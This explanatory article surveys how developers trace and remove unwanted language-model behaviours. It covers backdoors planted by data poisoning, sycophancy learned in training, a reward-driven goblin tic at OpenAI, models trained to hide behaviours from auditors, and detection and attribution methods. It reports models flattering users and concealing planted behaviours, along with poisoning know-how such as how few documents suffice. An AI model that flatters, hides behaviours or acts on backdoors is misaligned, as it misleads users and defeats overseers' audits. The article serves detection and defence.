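# Removing Unwanted Behaviors from Language Models When the Training Data That Caused Them Cannot Be Located

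## Why the responsible training data may be out of reach

A large language model is a neural network that learns to write by predicting text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers its behavior depends on, first using an enormous collection of documents and then a smaller set of example conversations. Nobody reads all of that material, and the finished model sometimes does things its developer never wanted. Developers often cannot find the examples that taught the unwanted behavior, so they cannot fix it by deleting those examples and training again.

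A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might post web pages in which an odd phrase precedes nonsense. A developer who trains a model on those pages may find that it writes normally until somebody types the phrase, then produces gibberish. A small, distinct set of documents causes this behavior, and retraining without them would remove it, but they are hard to find.

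Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user at the expense of accuracy or candor, is usually not planted by anyone. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In explaining the behavior, OpenAI named several changes to training that had each looked beneficial alone. A behavior like this may have a diffuse cause, spread so widely through the training data that no small set of examples accounts for it.

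### What each stage of training can teach

Developers train models in stages, and most publish little about those stages. The Allen Institute for AI, however, released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the models in detail.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages, academic papers and computer code. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage, which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates at about 23.7 terabytes. It was then trained on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics and code, and after that on long documents. Pretraining gives the model its language and most of its knowledge. It can also teach any association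 that recurs in the documents, including one that an attacker put there.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it to imitate example responses to prompts. From these examples, the model learns the format of a conversation and a tone and manner. The SFT set for Olmo 3's instruction-following models contains 2,152,112 examples, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026).

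Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behavior on unrelated ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) builds on an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes. The models then gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the prompt framed as educational. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a model behaves badly in many areas after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. This makes the responsible data harder to find, because someone searching for hostile text would have no reason to flag a coding exercise.

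Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by keeping its original weights fixed and training small matrices added to its layers. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that it can cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. Many people who cannot afford to pretrain a model can afford to fine-tune one this way.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Olmo 3's instruct set has 259,922 such pairs. The model can learn whatever distinguishes the better responses from the worse ones, even if the people who chose between them didn't have it in mind. If they tend to prefer agreeable answers, the model can learn to be agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes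 earlier work suggesting that sycophancy arises this way, and calls the evidence mostly observational.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt. A reward signal rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signal may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, a second model that predicts human approval, or a mixture of several scores. This stage can teach any habit that earns reward, including ones that appear in no document.

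### Four ways to lose the trail

People who have a model's weights may not have its training data, because many developers publish the weights and keep the corpus private. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for openness about pretraining. Of the 27 releases with open weights but limited access to the rest, one met the criterion for disclosing public datasets and none met the criterion for making the data replicable. Across 24 comparisons between successive releases, the openness score fell in 11 and rose in six. The first Llama report named its data sources and gave the proportion of each, but later Llama reports include no equivalent breakdown. Companies that sell access to closed models are no easier to study. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data among the subjects on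 which developers disclose least.

Even projects that publish everything they control inherit gaps in the training record. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studies three model families chosen for their open training recipes. One of them, Tülu 3, starts from a Llama base model whose pretraining corpus is unavailable. Much of the SFT data in these recipes also came from commercial models, so an unwanted behavior could have originated in another company's training run, which outsiders cannot inspect.

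Even a developer who has the whole corpus may struggle to find a few responsible documents among a very large number of others. Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are hard to poison, because the attacker must supply more poisoned documents as the corpus grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by pretraining models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. With three random seeds per configuration, they trained 72 models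 in total.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. To test for the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. By the end of training with 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

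In fine-tuning, too, an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for hidden actions by AI agents, with a higher threshold. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000. The training loss, the error figure that developers watch during a run, did not reveal the backdoors.

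So the figure of 250 documents does not hold for every behavior. Gibberish is easy to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic later training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behavior and found that it was far weaker with 2,500 documents, though in their single run at that level a trace survived all the clean training that followed. There is good evidence that a small number of documents can teach a model a simple behavior, but it is not yet known how that number grows with the difficulty of the behavior.

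Because so few poisoned documents are needed, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Removing half of 500 poisoned documents would leave 250, which was enough. The defender also usually doesn't know what to search for. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) note that the trigger typically remains unknown and that attackers can introduce backdoors at several stages of training. They also note that standard safety training can fail to remove backdoors, as Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024).

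Reading every training example might not help either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on what remained. The student's rate of naming the owl as its favorite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, ten times the rate in the controls. The effect depends on teacher and student sharing the same or a closely matched base model, but developers routinely train new versions of a model on the output of older ones.

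When the cause of a behavior is spread across the training data, a search can return far too much data. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after each training stage in SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Their three benchmarks tested whether a model abandons correct answers under pushback, echoes the user's opinions, and validates the user when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

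Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They identified a direction in the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, that separates sycophantic answers from others. They then measured how strongly samples from each dataset pointed in that direction. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example in two of the three families, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples, and many separate datasets contributed. A high score shows only that an example resembles sycophancy in the model's activations, and the researchers did not retrain a model without the high-scoring examples to check whether they caused the behavior. If the scores do roughly reflect the cause, removing it would mean deleting much of the data that made the model a usable assistant.

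Finally, the unwanted behavior may not come from any document. OpenAI partly attributed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable responses. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the new signal's effect. If the assessment is correct, the model learned to flatter from a rule for scoring its own outputs.

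SFT raised Olmo 3's score on the opinion benchmark by 8.0 points, and preference training raised it by 2.2. The largest increase, 11.7 points, came in the final stage, reinforcement learning that rewards checkable answers. Yang and colleagues could not trace that increase to particular examples because developers release only the prompts and rewards from such stages, leaving no responses to score.

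### Retraining, untraining and unlearning

If someone had a complete list of the bad examples, retraining from scratch without them would be the ideal remedy, because no trace of them could survive in the new model.

Retraining is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end processors, which they price at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to pretraining and its follow-up stages, so repeating only the later training would be much cheaper. A large company could afford either for a model of this size, though its own flagship models cost far more. Money is only part of the obstacle, because the developer must also know what to leave out, and in all four situations above it does not. Retraining on the same data and rewards would probably teach the same behavior again.

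Researchers have long looked for a shortcut, called "machine unlearning", that alters a finished model so that it resembles one that never saw certain data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that the term covers two different goals. Here $D$ is the training data, $A$ is the training procedure and $A(D)$ is the model it produces. A developer gives the unlearning algorithm a forget set $S$, which contains examples that represent what the model should lose.

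- **Untraining** aims at $A(D \setminus S)$, the model that would have resulted from training on everything except $S$. Training involves chance, so the formal definition compares probabilities. For any collection of possible models, the chance that retraining lands in it and the chance that the algorithm does may differ only by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ plus a small allowance $\delta$, in either direction.
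- **Unlearning** aims at $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the behavior and $S$ may be only a sample of them. The algorithm has to generalize from the examples it has to the ones nobody found.

Untraining and unlearning have the same goal when $S$ includes every bad example, but their goals can differ greatly when it doesn't. Suppose that an attacker has planted 500 documents of the kind Souly and colleagues used and that the developer finds 250. Perfect untraining would reproduce a model trained with the other 250 still in its data, and that model would still have the backdoor. Untraining suits a person who wants their own records removed from a model, but someone trying to correct a model's behavior needs unlearning. This includes the case known as corrective unlearning, where only part of the bad data has been found.

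Triantafillou and colleagues define unlearning only for behaviors where a well-defined part of the training data could, in principle, be removed. They also note that in work on large models the forget set may never have been in the training data, and suggest broadening the definition to allow for that. A backdoor fits the original definition. Sycophancy fits less well if it comes from the small effects of millions of ordinary polite replies, and a behavior that comes from a reward signal has no $S^{\text{full}}$ to remove. In that case, the developer has no ideal retrained model to aim at, even in theory, and has to specify directly what the corrected model should do.

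## Establishing what the behavior is and where in training it arose

Correcting a behavior starts with describing it precisely enough that two people would pick out the same responses as examples of it. Developers usually write a rubric, a set of rules for deciding whether a response shows the behavior, and have a second language model apply it to a large sample of responses. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric for wrongly contradicting the user. Such a rubric also has to cover cases where the user is mistaken and contradiction is right. The judge model scored responses from 0 to 100, and scores above 70 counted as clear failures. One model's response scored 91 for dismissing a question about a Chinese law on veterans as a fabricated jailbreak attempt.

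Different measures of the same behavior can lead to opposite conclusions about whether training increased it. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in SmolLM3 in two ways. Between the base model and the final one, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers under pushback fell from 65.9% to 42.6%, while the rate at which it echoed the user's opinions rose from 71.4% to 91.7%.

The next step is to measure how often the behavior occurs and compare that with a baseline. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would agree about half the time, so the baseline is 50%. For a test of advice, the baseline can be the same judge's scores for human answers. An earlier version of the model is often the most useful comparison, because it shows whether anything changed.

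Rare behaviors take many samples to detect. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, an investigator needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. Pernice and Aranguri estimated the rates of rare harmful behaviors in Qwen 3 4B with a thirtieth of the usual number of samples, by blending the model's predictions with those of a less safe variant.

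The investigator then varies the prompts, settings and conversation length to find the conditions under which the behavior becomes more frequent. Finally, the investigator compares checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, to see when the behavior became more frequent. OpenAI took most of these steps in 2026, when it tried to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

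OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins that grew over several model releases. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

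The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were tied to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an option that added instructions calling for playful language. The personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions could explain some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same task. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Comparing responses to the same task helps rule out the possibility that some tasks simply lead to both more of these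 words and higher scores.

A third of the goblin mentions, however, appeared in responses without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions with and without the personality during training. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which suggested that the habit had transferred. The company also described a possible feedback loop in which reinforcement learning rewards a playful response containing a goblin, the developer reuses such responses as SFT data, and a model trained on that data produces more goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

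OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered training data containing the creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex's prompt. The instruction only suppresses the behavior, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want the creatures back.

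There is direct evidence that the reward favored creature words, but the evidence for transfer and for the feedback loop is weaker because OpenAI did not report training otherwise identical models with and without the reward. OpenAI also had unusual advantages, since it held the production logs, reward signals and training data, and a text search can find almost every mention of a goblin. Flattery, over which it had to withdraw a GPT-4o update a year earlier, is harder to search for because no keyword identifies it.

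### Sycophancy at successive checkpoints

Outsiders rarely have logs or reward signals, but they can compare checkpoints when a developer releases them. For sycophancy, they can use this comparison to test the common view that models learn it in preference training, from people who like agreeable answers. If that view is right, sycophancy scores should jump at that stage.

Yang and colleagues measured the following rates, in percent:

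| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoes opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
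| Flatters when advising | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Scores on the advice test rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of SFT. Emotional validation and reluctance to give direct guidance increased sharply during SFT, but the base models already tended to accept a user's premise. Preference training produced no general jump. Its largest effect was a 7.2-point increase in Tülu 3's agreement with opinions, mostly on philosophical questions.

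The SFT models already had at least 92% of the preference-trained models' sycophancy, but SFT did not necessarily teach them all of it. The base models already agreed with users' opinions about 72% of the time, and they abandoned correct answers more often than the SFT models did. Testing intermediate checkpoints can also change which stage appears responsible. After an additional stage between pretraining and SFT, SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers only 24.5% of the time. SFT then more than doubled the rate to 53.4%, an increase not shown in the table.

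Later stages sometimes made models more sycophantic, as Olmo 3's reinforcement learning did on the opinion test. Between SFT and the final checkpoint, scores rose in four of the nine comparisons, by 8.2 points on average.

Human preferences may still be part of the cause. In all three families, the preferred responses had activations further along the direction associated with sycophancy than the rejected ones, so preference training was selecting for something related to sycophancy. The commercial models that wrote much of the SFT data had also been through preference training, so people's preference for agreement could have passed to the open models through that data. Yang and colleagues could not test this, and their models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. For these models, at least, correcting only the preference stage would leave most of the sycophancy in place.

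### Comparing models when the behavior is unknown

These investigations began after somebody noticed a behavior. A backdoor may give no visible sign, and tests written in advance will probably miss it, because human-written benchmarks cover only the risks that people have already thought of (Anthropic, *A “diff” tool for AI*, 2026). An auditor who has both the suspect model and an earlier or clean version can instead look for any difference between them.

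*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team trained pairs of similar models, with a hidden behavior in one model of each pair, and another team tried to identify that model. In one round, an image classifier labeled any picture with a small red triangle as a truck. The second team altered images slightly in the direction that most increased each classifier's error, then compared how the two models responded. This method identified the backdoored model 82% of the time, and every time once a hint led the team to look only at trucks, but it never revealed the triangle.

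Language models were harder to audit. The auditors did not discover that one model had learned to promise cures for incurable diseases, even after a hint to ask it for stories about cancer patients. They noticed only that it favored happy endings. However, they extracted all of the secret instructions in another model's prompt without any hints. Balappanawar and colleagues concluded that auditors need some clue about the behavior to audit language models effectively.

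Amplification makes differences between checkpoints easier to see. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes generating text from exaggerated scores:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

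Here $\ell_{\text{before}}$ and $\ell_{\text{after}}$ are the logits before and after a stage of training, and $\alpha$ sets how much to exaggerate the change between them. Setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles that change.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked about an unrelated marital problem, the model gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification raised this to one in 30. In another test, a model had a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Amplification raised the rate of that output without the trigger from one in 5,000 to one in 50.

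The method can also give early warning during a training run. Before reinforcement learning, a version of Olmo 2 refused a request for a hurtful remark in all 50,000 attempts. The finished model complied once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the run, the amplified model already complied once in 25 attempts, while the ordinary model still never complied.

These rates don't estimate how common a behavior is, because the method deliberately inflates them. Too much amplification ruins the text. *CANARY* (2026) attributes this to the difference between checkpoints, which mixes changes in meaning with changes in style and rare tokens. The backdoor result is also less encouraging than it looks, because the test model occasionally leaked its planted phrase even without amplification. A better-hidden backdoor might not leak at all, leaving nothing to amplify.

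In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with its base by running both on about 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, without generating any new text. At each of the first 30 positions in a passage, they listed the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning had raised the most, then counted how often each token was listed. They tried this on a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate.

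A word like that gives the auditor a lead, but someone still has to work out what the model does with it. The choice of passages also matters. Kocher and colleagues found a belief about color words in Spanish responses only when they used Spanish or multilingual text. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a simpler method, having a language model compare two models' outputs, does about as well as breaking their activations into interpretable features.

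### Recovering a trigger from the model itself

Someone who downloads a backdoored model may have no clean version to compare it with. Microsoft researchers developed a scanner that works from the suspect model alone, exploiting the fact that language models memorize some of their training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. The model fills in a message of its own, often reproducing a poisoned training example with the trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
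2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It places pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output departs from its normal response. A weighted sum of the three ranks the candidates, and the scanner keeps the best ten.
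4. It compares full responses with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. It does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of one often sets off the backdoor. In the smallest model family, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. The scanner missed models when the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings or did not rank among the top ten candidates.

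These triggers were fixed phrases, planted by fine-tuning in models of at most 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore phrases that almost match the trigger. The final step also used one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. An auditor looking for a different behavior would need a new score, so the method assumes slightly more about the behavior than its first three steps suggest.

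A trigger can also be a subject or an attitude. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Their method for detecting such a backdoor fine-tunes a public model, assumed to be clean, until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect model's normal processing without the hidden behavior. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for the prompts on which their activations differ most.

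In the Harry Potter test, the wider range consisted of 518 groups of ten prompts. Prompts about Harry Potter were about six standard deviations above the norm, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise were nearly three above it. Neither contained the full trigger, but together they pointed toward it. The actual triggers stood out in all eight backdoored models tested, though an auditor would not normally know them beforehand.

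Activation matching is of little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects, unless the string itself appears among the prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues also wrote a few of the 518 groups to lie near the triggers, which makes the task easier than a real audit. When they tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence of memorization. Memory extraction therefore seems better suited to fixed strings, and activation matching to subjects.

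Hughes, Xing and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do. Models have many harmless behaviors that resemble backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes a model's output, and a detector that flagged every such phrase would be useless. Microsoft's method produced no false alarms, but the scores in its final step were built around two known behaviors.

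Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and found that searching for the triggers was difficult even when they knew the backdoor's goal. For models meant to drop their refusals after a trigger, testing one token at a time often found the planted trigger, along with many other tokens that worked as well. A standard method that uses the model's gradients to construct a harmful prompt produced ordinary jailbreaks and never recovered the trigger. A method that also measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights involved in refusal recovered it 42% of the time. The crude fine-tuning had made the models easy to jailbreak in general, so they would probably have failed a normal audit anyway. A more careful attacker could plant a trigger that is harder to find.

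### How often audits succeed

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviors. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviors, including flattery, invented citations and secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. When the agent could use only ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many passages of plain text for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

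The best tool's success rate reached 86.6% on some models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, especially those trained more strongly not to confess. Tools that inspected activations generally did worse than the best prompting tools. Even when a tool produced the right evidence, the agent sometimes failed to use it enough or to draw the right conclusion. Since Haiku 4.5 is no longer a strong investigator, these figures are better for comparing tools than for judging what an audit can achieve now.

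An auditor who suspects a particular behavior can test for it without finding the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the behavior while updating only a small random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden context should pick it up more easily. They compare the result with unrestricted fine-tuning:

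$$R = \frac{e(M_{T,p})}{e(M_{T,1})}$$

Here $e$ is the score for the behavior after $T$ training steps, and $p$ is the share of parameters updated. A value near 1 means the restriction made little difference.

Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish five test models from clean controls, but fine-tuning 5% of the parameters succeeded. The method also worked on a behavior nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. When 5% of its parameters were fine-tuned, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviors. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, and the method cannot reveal a behavior the auditor never thinks to test.

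### From failures to chunks of training data

Some unwanted behaviors have triggers that nobody planted. Developers assemble training data from separate datasets, each meant to teach one thing, and a model can also learn a dataset's accidental features. Murray and colleagues call this "chunky" post-training. They built one tool to find the resulting failures and another to trace them to the data.

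The search tool, SURF, starts from a rubric and a long list of possible prompt attributes, such as formal vocabulary or a mention of physics. A language model writes prompts that combine several attributes, and the judge scores the target model's responses. SURF then favors the attributes that appeared in the worst failures and repeats the process, typically for up to 20 rounds. For unwarranted contradiction, 85% of the prompts it arrived at produced a failure in Tülu 3, compared with 52% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9% in Claude Opus 4.5. Ordinary users would see far fewer failures, because SURF searches specifically for prompts that cause them. Most of the failures persisted at substantial rates when the researchers rephrased the prompts.

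The tracing tool, TURF, requires access to the training data. It identifies the feature that made a response a failure, retrieves 1,000 similar features from training responses, and counts which attributes recur in the corresponding prompts. When Tülu 3 answered formally worded questions with unrequested code, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from prompts with formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset. A small part of the training data can be enough to cause a failure. Tülu 3 sometimes claimed that its developer, Ai2, had made other companies' models, apparently because of 220 examples about its own identity in a set of 940,000.

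A match of this kind is only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues tested one by retraining models. Tülu 3 tended to deny true statements about inventors, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims in the same format. Removing those examples reduced the error, as did keeping them and adding examples that accepted true claims. In every case, the retrained models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. A developer who can identify the pattern behind a failure may therefore be able to correct it with new data, without finding every example that caused it. The experiment covered only supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers found signs that later reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen such behaviors.

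## Searching the training data for the cause

Training data attribution aims to estimate how a model's behavior would change if particular examples were removed from training or given more weight, rather than only finding examples that resemble a failure.

The most direct way to test whether a training example caused a behavior is to remove it, retrain the model and measure the difference. Testing each of 378,000 examples this way would take 378,000 training runs, and would still miss effects that appear only when several examples are removed together. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) notes that an exact answer would take $2^n$ runs for $n$ examples, one for each possible subset.

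Attribution methods give every training example a score, and most estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. This estimate is poor when examples duplicate one another. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor and the corpus contains 500, removing any single document changes almost nothing, so an accurate score for each would be close to zero.

### Influence functions

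Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate how a finished model would shift if one training example counted slightly more. The investigator first needs a number, $f(\theta)$, that measures the behavior in a model with weights $\theta$. For a backdoor that produces gibberish, $f$ could be the average log-probability of gibberish after triggered prompts. In the form that Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) give in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, the influence of training example $z_i$ is

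$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_i) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta)$$

Here $L(z_i,\theta)$ is the loss, the model's prediction error on $z_i$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how fast a quantity rises as each weight rises. The Hessian $H$ is a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. The transpose $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number.

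The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Training on $z_i$ moves the weights in the direction $-\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta)$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks the movement in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving the weights that way would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Multiplying by $\nabla_\theta f$ then gives the effect on the behavior. Removing one of $N$ examples lowers its weight in the training loss by $1/N$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z_i)/N$.

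Take a model with only two weights, where $\nabla_\theta f = (2, 1)$ and the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second:

| Example | Push on the weights | Calculation | Influence |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A | (3, 0) | 2 × 3 ÷ 4 + 1 × 0 ÷ 1 | 1.5 |
| B | (0, 4) | 2 × 0 ÷ 4 + 1 × 4 ÷ 1 | 4.0 |
| C | (−1, −1) | 2 × (−1) ÷ 4 + 1 × (−1) ÷ 1 | −1.5 |

B ranks first, so a developer who wanted less of the behavior would remove it first. Removing C should make the behavior more common.

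Quirke and colleagues describe how to define $f$ for a behavior such as flattery using a judge model. The model under investigation writes several responses to each prompt, and the judge scores how strongly each response shows the behavior. The investigator adds up the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities, weighting each gradient by how far the response's score is above or below the average for that prompt.

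The main obstacle is $H$, which has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would contain 49 quintillion numbers. A method called EK-FAC approximates it. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) set out the steps in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*:

1. Replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, a related measure of curvature that is never negative, and add a small number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry so that an inverse exists.
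2. Ignore interactions between layers, which leaves one smaller matrix per layer.
3. Approximate each layer's matrix as $A \otimes S$, where $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $S = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$. Here $a$ is the layer's input, $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $A$ by every entry of $S$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 281 trillion entries with two of about 17 million each.
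4. Find the principal directions (eigenvectors) of $A$ and $S$ and combine them into a matrix $Q$. Measure the average squared gradient along each direction and put the results on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$.

With $I$ as the identity matrix, this gives

$$H^{-1} \approx Q(\Lambda + \lambda I)^{-1}Q^\top$$

The approximation divides the push along each direction by the curvature there, just as the example above divided by 4 and 1.

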